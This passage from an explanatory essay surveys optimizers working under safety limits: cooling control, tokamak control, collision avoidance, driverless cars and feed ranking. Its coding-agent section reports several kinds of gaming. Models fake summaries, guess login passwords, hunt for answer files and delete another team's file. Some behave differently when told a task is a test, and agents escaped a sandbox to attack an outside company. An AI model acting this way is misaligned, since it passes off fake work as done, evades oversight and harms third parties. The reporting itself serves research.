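In a typical envelope, the optimizer proposes an action, such as a new pump speed, and separate rules accept, alter or reject it. If they reject it, or the optimizer proposes nothing usable, a simpler controller takes over. The rules can be much simpler than the optimizer because they only have to recognize forbidden actions. They are also applied before the action reaches the equipment, just as the slow checks after chip placement are run before a chip goes into production.

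### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres use chillers, pumps and cooling towers to remove heat from their servers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. A lower PUE is better, and the ideal value is 1.

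PUE is a proxy for energy efficiency, and an optimizer could improve it while using more energy. Suppose the computing equipment uses 100 units of energy and everything else uses 20, for a PUE of 120/100, or 1.20. Letting the rooms get warmer might save 5 units of cooling energy but make the fans inside the servers use 6 more. Those fans count as computing equipment, so PUE improves to 121/106, or 1.14, even though total energy use rises from 120 to 121.

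A temperature limit can stop an optimizer from saving energy by running the servers hotter. DeepMind's system used two additional sets of networks to forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, and checked its recommendations against the plant's limits. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, who led the project, says the system kept to the same temperatures as the human operators. The savings therefore did not come from hotter servers.

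At first, people carried out the recommendations by hand. Gao recalls sitting with plant operators in Iowa and deciding that the AI had "learned the wrong thing", but they tried its advice anyway and energy use fell sharply. In live tests, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Like Move 37, the advice was surprising but served its purpose. Bad advice within the limits would mostly have wasted electricity, so trying it was fairly safe.

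*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how DeepMind later let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors and looks for the actions that will use the least energy. It discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently and checks the rest against the operators' constraints. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen actions against a second set of constraints, so a fault in the cloud software doesn't disable both checks. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the older rules.

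Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the plants' past performance grew from 12% to about 30%, according to the company's own figures. DeepMind had set narrow limits, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the limits later.

One operator was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. During a tornado watch in the Midwest, it changed a plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive but that saved energy under those conditions, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018).

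(*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count Google's system as reinforcement learning until a public primary source confirms it. The system is an optimizer in either case, because it searches for the actions with the lowest predicted energy use.)

### Fifty-nine rules for a chiller plant

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, a building-management company, to control the chillers at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller, BCOOLER, in much more detail than Google has given for its data centres.

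The objective is to use as little energy as possible. Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 constraints on its actions. Ten neural networks then predict how much energy each combination would use and how it would affect 24 sensor readings that have to stay within limits. BCOOLER discards a combination if

*μ* + *σ* > *u*

where *μ* is the networks' average prediction for a reading, *σ* measures how much they disagree, and *u* is the upper limit. If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F, a combination passes when *σ* is 0.3 but fails when it is 0.6.

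BCOOLER usually chooses among the remaining combinations by adding the same kind of penalty to predicted energy use. This makes it harder for BCOOLER to exploit errors in the networks, the way the search for new proteins exploited errors in AlphaFold. About 5% of the time, it instead favours promising combinations for which the networks' predictions differ, so that it can learn from the results.

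The penalty can't catch a mistake that all ten networks share. Early versions' predictions depended little on the actions, because the old rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings and the training data showed little about the effects of changing them. Luo and colleagues discovered this by testing the networks on relationships that engineers already understood, such as the extra energy used by running two chillers when one would be enough.

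BCOOLER was also subject to outside checks. The building's management system could alter BCOOLER's actions before they reached the equipment. If BCOOLER violated a constraint by too much, or found no acceptable action, the rule-based controller took over. The developers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand.

In three-month trials at each site, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. It stayed within the limits on sensor readings about as often as the rule-based controller. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, which made the comparison fairly demanding.

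### When the limits are wrong

Writing the constraints took a lot of work because facility managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Fixed limits reliably block only what someone has listed, so an incomplete list leaves the same gap as an incomplete objective.

Constraints were also often too strict. Some conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others blocked actions that the rule-based controller took routinely. The team found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax the constraints. An overly strict limit is safer than a missing one, but it wastes energy, and people may not notice it unless they have something to compare it with.

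Even a sensible limit depends on accurate measurements. At one point BCOOLER was keeping the supply water as warm as its limit allowed, which was 45°F on the main supply sensor. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so BCOOLER set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a clever correction for a miscalibrated sensor. They are right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, but if the main sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F, and a check that relied on that sensor would not have detected it.

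### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, inside a ring-shaped vessel. Fusion researchers want to try different plasma shapes, but each new shape normally requires a lot of work on the control system. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A single network sets the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second, too fast for an operator to approve each action.

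The reward combines many targets, such as the plasma's current, its position and up to 32 points on its outline. The program turns the error on each target into a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores using weights. Some of the formulas emphasize the worst score, so the network can't make up for neglecting one target simply by doing very well on another. For example, if two equally weighted targets score 0.9 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5, but their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

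Degrave and colleagues trained the network in a simulator, usually for one to three days, with 5,000 copies running at once. The search could therefore have exploited errors in the simulated physics, as Sims's creatures did. The researchers knew some of the conditions that their simulator represented poorly. They used penalties to keep the network away from those conditions, and they ended a simulated run with a large negative reward if it entered certain forbidden conditions. This method, which they call "learned-region avoidance", removes the incentive to exploit an error only where the researchers know the simulator is unreliable.

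The same method helped with a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies sometimes stick at zero current when a coil's current changes direction, so the researchers penalized currents near zero, and the network learned to use a higher voltage to get through the change. They also varied the plasma's properties from run to run, because they could not know their exact values in a real experiment.

The networks worked on the real tokamak without further training. In a test that changed the plasma's current, shape and position, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres that the researchers had considered reasonable targets. Other networks produced several unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of control.

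When the researchers specified only the plasma's position and current in the reward, the network made the plasma less elongated, which removed a vertical instability and made the plasma easier to control. This was harmless, but elongated plasmas hold their heat better, so a researcher who wanted good confinement and forgot to specify the shape would have been disappointed. As Russell's argument predicts, the optimizer changed a variable that the objective omitted, though not to a dangerous extreme.

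Most of the limits in this experiment were part of training, so they don't provide full protection. A network that has learned to avoid a forbidden region may still enter it. Degrave and colleagues say their controllers are not guaranteed to prevent disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma. For a tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a separate protection system, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

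Later work on TCV dealt with the end of an experiment, when operators have to reduce the current without losing control of the plasma. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Allen Wang, Pau and colleagues trained a model that combined physics with data from 311 earlier experiments. They used it with reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns that would stay clear of instability limits even if the model was somewhat wrong. The plans improved shutdowns on the real machine. Planning the whole shutdown beforehand also gives people time to examine it, which they can't do with a network that chooses new voltages every tenth of a millisecond.

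### Collision advice for pilots

Large aircraft carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. People wrote the rules of the existing system, TCAS II, by hand. An optimizer computes the rules of its successor, ACAS X, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos describe in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012).

The designers start with a model that gives the probabilities of how two aircraft will move over the next second. They assign a large cost to a near collision and smaller costs to alerts, reversed instructions and other things that bother pilots. The optimizer works backward from the moment when the aircraft would meet and calculates the lowest expected cost *J* of each situation *s*:

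*J*(*s*) = minₐ [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]

Here *a* is a possible piece of advice, *c* is its immediate cost, and the sum averages over the situations *s*′ that might come next. The search finishes before the flight, and its results go into a large table that the aircraft consults in the air. The system can choose only from a short list of instructions, and additional rules suppress some of these, such as an instruction to descend when the aircraft is close to the ground.

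The penalties for near collisions and alerts determine how cautious the system is. If a near collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01, for example, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. A lower penalty for alerts would prevent more collisions but also interrupt more safe flights, and pilots might begin to ignore the alerts. No one could work out the right balance in advance, so the developers repeatedly simulated large numbers of encounters, looked at what went wrong, adjusted the penalties and computed a new table.

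Simulations can still miss rare failures. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved under what conditions each instruction keeps two aircraft apart, given stated assumptions about how they move. They compared these results with a development version of ACAS X and found situations in which its advice was unsafe. This can happen even when the optimizer works perfectly, because it minimizes the average penalty and so may allow a collision in a situation to which the model assigns a very low probability. A proof has to cover that situation too. Finding such cases before the system goes into service gives developers a chance to correct them.

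### Driverless cars

Driverless cars operate in the least enclosed environment of these examples. They are also less clearly optimizers. Training searches for network weights that score well, and the driving system compares possible paths while the car is moving. But developers can't write down a complete score for good driving, so the networks also learn from examples of how people drive. A system that partly imitates people is less likely to find bizarre solutions than one that only maximizes a score.

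In its own analyses, Waymo has found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Such averages give little information about unusual situations. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite the headline, the order covers only California. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and the DMV said the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to correct it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another car tried to get past a police traffic break.

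The DMV called the incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard, though Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

There is no public evidence that the cars entered the closures because doing so earned a better score. It seems more likely that they failed to recognize the closures or respond to them, which would make the problem more like KataGo's trouble with rings than specification gaming.

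The incidents also show why an envelope is harder to build for a car than for a chiller. The rule "never enter a closed lane" is easy to write, but enforcing it requires a system that can recognize a closed lane from cones, signs, parked trucks or a police officer's gestures. If that system depends on another neural network, the envelope can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Falling back is harder too, because a car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger, while a cooling plant can return to its old rules.

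California's restriction avoids the recognition problem because a map is enough to identify freeways. It also prevents every driverless freeway trip in the state, including those that would have gone well.

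## Language-model agents graded by automatic tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands until it has finished a programming task. Engineers can block its access to any file or network connection, which ought to make it easier to confine than a driverless car. But the agent needs many files to do its work, and sometimes it can also reach the tests that score it.

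### Rewards that a program can check

Developers train these agents partly by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a math problem, the program may simply compare the final answer with a known one.

*Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually set up programming tasks for models. They copy a public software project, rewind it to just before somebody fixed a bug, and give the model the bug report. They then score the model's work with hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Nobody has to read the model's work, so developers can do this on a very large scale.

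The scoring is as exact as in Go, but passing the tests is only a proxy for fixing the bug. A model might delete the tests, write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or make the program exit early with a success signal. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a nearly hopeless game of tic-tac-toe to language models, and they sometimes chose to edit the file that held the board. They had the same objective as a board-game program but more actions to choose from.

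A model is most likely to learn to cheat from hard tasks. Suppose it cheats in 2 of every 100 attempts, and cheating always passes the tests. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, about 78 of the 80 successes are honest, and training mostly reinforces good programming. If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, about two of the three successes are cheats, and training mostly reinforces cheating.

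### Eight chances to cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often finished models game their tasks. They defined gaming in the usual way, as scoring highly through unintended actions, and built eight settings. They classed data entry and the two programming settings as coding tasks.

| Setting | Task | What counted as gaming |
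|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a friendly or a hostile customer, then share a link for rating the service | Withholding the link more often from the hostile customer |
| Data entry | Summarize three articles, one of which is an empty file | Inventing a summary that passes the check |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding advice to replace the email assistant more often than advice to replace a Slack assistant |
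| Sales | Record the day's confirmed sales, which fall short of a quota | Reaching the quota with invalid sales |
| Easy programming | Pass a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output | Passing them all, including the wrong one |
| Hard programming | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Revealed score | Answer a question with a note that a particular wrong answer will score highly | Choosing the wrong answer |
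| Rewarded action | Choose between a good action and a bad one that earns more | Choosing the bad one |

Every leading model tested gamed the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. But in one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an empty file, read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

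Some of the settings are debatable. The sales instructions made the quota the agent's "top priority" and told it only to "avoid" large discounts. When the researchers explicitly prohibited invalid sales, gaming fell almost to zero, so some of the earlier cases may have been reasonable readings of vague instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their settings may be ambiguous, but note that in most of them at least one model rarely gamed.

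### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they usually learn to do this through verifiable rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such models with their versions from before this training, including DeepSeek's R1 with its predecessor V3. All four gamed more after the training, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest rise was for a model whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other models.

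On average, gaming rose by 43% in the five non-coding settings and by 301%, or about fourfold, in the coding ones. All four models had trained on mathematics and programming problems. They may have learned to exploit tests there, or the training may have taught them a general style of reasoning that leads to more exploits. The researchers could not tell which, partly because companies keep the training tasks of their leading models private.

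Part of the increase also comes from greater competence, as Krakovna and colleagues would have predicted. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they were also less able to fake completing the task.

Letting a finished model reason for longer had a much weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more overall at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

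The settings are simpler than most real work, and none involves a long programming project. The models are also well behind those of December 2026, so the comparison before and after training is now more useful than the ranking.

### Searching for the answer

Gui tested newer models on 20 difficult bugs from large projects such as Linux. He had blocked the network and removed every trace of the later fixes, so no agent could look up the answers. Nearly every model still tried to, usually after its own attempt to fix the bug had stalled. Agents searched the project's history, then the raw storage beneath that history, then the rest of the disk. They rarely did this on easier problems.

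Gui thinks models learned this habit from training tasks where the project's history still contained the answer. That is plausible, but his count may be too high, because his most serious category includes listing the machine's installed software, which an engineer might do for innocent reasons.

An agent can also pass the tests without looking for the answer, by writing code that does little besides pass them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones.

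The gap between the two scores was larger for smaller models. A weak agent can fail the hidden tests through lack of skill rather than gaming, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that stronger optimizers game more.

### What Anthropic found in its own training

Developers can see much more of this cheating than outsiders can because they have the training records. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives rates from automatic screening of training episodes. Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. The screening flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that recent models shared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

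These figures suggest that the checks on coding tasks keep nearly all cheating from being rewarded. At a rate of 0.06%, though, training would still reinforce cheating about 600 times in a million episodes.

The results were worse for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Some tasks opened on a login page but supplied no password, so training rewarded the model for guessing common ones such as "admin123". Anthropic then built a test with login pages, and every Claude model tried to guess the credentials every time. In other new computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated in about 15% of runs, for example by searching for answer files.

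Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and found that around half either encouraged cheating or made it easy. It temporarily removed them from future training. The company had tested new tasks for loopholes before using them, but the older models it used for testing could not find some of the exploits. It also had not rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when given much more computing time.

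This is a practical example of Yudkowsky's warning about systems that seem safe until they become more capable. The tasks had passed inspection because the inspector was weaker than the model later trained on them, but Anthropic caught the problem during training by having people read what the model was doing.

### Rates in late 2026

Independent tests show very large differences between models. The security company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Cheating includes crossing a boundary or defeating the point of the task. In one run, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results from early December.

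| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few tasks, small differences mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, and several of the most capable models are near the top of the table. Greater capability evidently doesn't have to bring more cheating, at least of the kinds that Gray Swan measures. (The company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.)

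### Telling models not to cheat

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two simple remedies. In the three coding settings, where models could not complete the task honestly, they gave models an alternative, such as skipping the faulty item. This cut gaming sharply for OpenAI's and xAI's models but left it unchanged or slightly higher for the others. It worked best in data entry, where the rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. They also told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate, but the effect was smaller in the programming settings. Real users would benefit less because they can't forbid an exploit they haven't thought of.

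In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity puzzles with and without instructions against cheating. Without the instructions, 37.1% of passing runs involved cheating, such as finding a published solution on the web. The instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own infrastructure. This shift resembles Bostrom's smile story, in which each new prohibition led the AI to another method, but here the overall cheating rate fell by about three-quarters.

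Instructions have backfired elsewhere too. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that an instruction not to cheat on impossible computer-use tasks raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 24.0% to 31.6%, though it lowered the rate of the newer Claude Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%.

Better tests don't rely on the model's cooperation. Gui's agents got nothing from their searches because he had deleted the answers, and Lean's Comparator stops a prover from changing the theorem. Hidden tests can expose code that works only in expected cases, as Zhao and colleagues' tests did with GPU kernels. But someone has to write such tests for each task, and a model that trains on them for long enough may find their gaps too.

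### How much it matters

One can reasonably argue that agents faking solutions to pass tests isn't a major worry. A developer who opens a file can usually spot a list of memorized test answers, and agents leave a record of the commands they run. Rates of this cheating have fallen in some model families, as they did between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. If somebody reviews the work before using it, a fake solution mostly wastes time, like a bad chip layout that fails its timing check.

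The opposing worry is that patching the obvious exploits leaves the subtle ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, describes a benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In some runs that at first looked wrongly marked as cheating, Fable's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The post concludes that Fable makes false claims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that only blatant cheating has become rarer.

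In one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's behavior resembles that of Ofria's digital organisms, which passed his test by behaving differently during it. A more innocent explanation is that the sentence hinted at what the testers wanted. peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

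Anthropic's own data raise a similar doubt. Its researchers examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety tests and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, it's hard to know how far a low cheating rate in a test applies to ordinary use.

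The damage has sometimes spread beyond the test. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents of agents leaving their sandboxes and taking unauthorized actions. The Hugging Face attack affected an outside company, but it falls just short of a specification disaster as defined here because it began in a test rather than in a deployed product.

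The reassuring case also depends on someone reading the agent's work. Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark because coding agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves automatic tests as the main check.

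## Recommender systems that maximize engagement

Social media companies choose posts for hundreds of millions of people and can't ask each of them whether each post was worth seeing. But they can record exactly what people do, such as clicking, replying, sharing or continuing to watch. They call these responses *engagement* and rank posts by how much of it they expect. Engagement is a proxy for value to the user, which the companies seldom measure.

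### From predictions to a feed

In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what happens when somebody opens the app:

1. The system gathers a few thousand recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, a neural network predicts about sixty responses, including the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, share it or report it.
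3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It then adjusts the totals, for example by multiplying a stranger's post by 0.75 and marking down repeated posts by one author.
5. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, since later checks may remove some.

What the user does next becomes part of the history that shapes the next selection. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. With some invented probabilities, the sum works like this:

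| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Insult to the user's party | 2% | 4% | 0 | 0.21 |
| The same insult, slightly riskier | 2% | 4% | 0.05% | 0.09 |

The insult ranks above the photo because the user will probably argue with it, but a 1-in-2,000 chance that the user will report it puts it back below. The report weight is huge partly because reports are so rare.

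The network only predicts responses, and people set the weights that determine how much each response counts. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply that drew an answer from the tweet's author counted as much as 75 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that platforms adjust such weights frequently, and that Twitter updated its published ones soon after releasing them.

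### Clicks, minutes and comments

YouTube at first recommended the videos that people were most likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Suppose 20% of the people shown a video that promises a scandal click on it and leave after 30 seconds, while 5% of the people shown a lecture click on it and stay for six minutes. The scandal video averages 6 seconds of viewing each time it is shown and the lecture averages 18, so ranking by watch time favors the lecture even though it gets fewer clicks.

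Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, recalled on the company's blog in 2021 that views fell by 20% as soon as the change took effect. YouTube kept the change anyway because views, which it had been maximizing, were a bad proxy. Watch time was also flawed, since it favoured longer videos and counted an hour that the viewer regretted the same as any other hour. YouTube later began asking samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict the ratings. In 2019 it started recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting false medical cures.

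Facebook's best-known change, in January 2018, was to favour "meaningful social interactions". People had been posting and commenting less, and the company cited research suggesting that passively scrolling through videos and news left them feeling worse. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021 list the weights: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, with more credit for interactions between people who were close.

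Arguments also produce substantial comments. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted to suit the new formula. One party in Poland told Facebook that the change had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Thousands of people who wanted an audience were optimizing alongside the ranker, by searching for posts that it would score highly. They had far more freedom than the ranker, which could only choose among existing posts.

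In 2020 Facebook stopped using part of the formula for posts about politics and health, and cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. According to the documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the first change to other subjects if that would noticeably reduce interactions.

### Do people want what the ranker shows them?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of tweets collected from each of 806 American users in February 2023. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about every tweet without being told which set it came from. The second set provides a baseline, since a user's feed could be angry because of the accounts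 they chose to follow rather than because of the ranking.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also felt worse about those opponents afterwards. But when Milli's team asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the ranked tweets scored slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They scored lower only when the tweets were political, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for politics at least, people were spending time on tweets they said they didn't want.

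Engagement ranking gave people roughly what they wanted on most subjects but failed on one important subject, which supports a narrower complaint than the one often made. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) points to replies as the reason X amplifies posts that conflict with users' values. The researchers surveyed 715 American users about their values in autumn 2024 and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while the posts that X amplified tended not to. The mismatch showed up in replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to influence the ranking disproportionately, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).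 Stanford University's summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), is therefore a little too broad in saying that people engage more with content they disagree with. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, more or less confirmed this. In a post on X quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that X had known that people who replied angrily got more of the same. In July 2026 X raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called this a 15-fold boost, but JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. In the example above, if the holiday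 photo comes from a friend, its score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and it ranks above the insult.

Ranking by what people say they want would have problems too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by their stated preferences, and the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The pool held only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a real platform might do better.

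### Simulated viewers on YouTube

For years critics accused YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" toward extreme videos. Researchers can test this with automated accounts, which remove human choice from the experiment. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 of them in a 2023 study, training each on videos of a particular political leaning and then following the recommendations. The recommended videos matched the account's politics but did not become meaningfully more extreme as the account followed more of them. Videos from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, became more common but never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations. More than a third of the accounts still encountered at least one.

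An automated account that follows every recommendation shows what YouTube offers, but not what a person would have watched otherwise. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by giving their accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts kept copying the person's actual choices, while others switched to following recommendations. On average, viewing was less partisan on the accounts that followed recommendations, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. As Milli and colleagues note, other studies found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere.

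These results cast serious doubt on the rabbit-hole story for recent years. They can't show what YouTube did before its 2019 changes, because nobody can run the old ranker again.

### Changes of opinion

The largest experiments on whether feed ranking changes people's attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one in date order. People spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers detected no change in polarization or other key attitudes.

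In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's ranking but demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 people, this cut such posts from 54% to 36% of what they saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed measurably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations.

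One explanation is that the algorithm had already had its full effect on people's views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* because X let users choose between a ranked feed and one in date order. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 Americans to use a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks. As on Facebook, switching the ranking off changed no political attitudes. But switching it on for people who had been using date order moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They had started following conservative activists whom the ranked feed showed them, and people keep following such accounts after the ranking is switched off.

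The experiment on X is good evidence that a ranker can change opinions, and a good reason not to read too much into the experiments at Meta. It is weaker evidence against engagement as an objective, because it tested X's whole system rather than that objective alone. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between parties changed.

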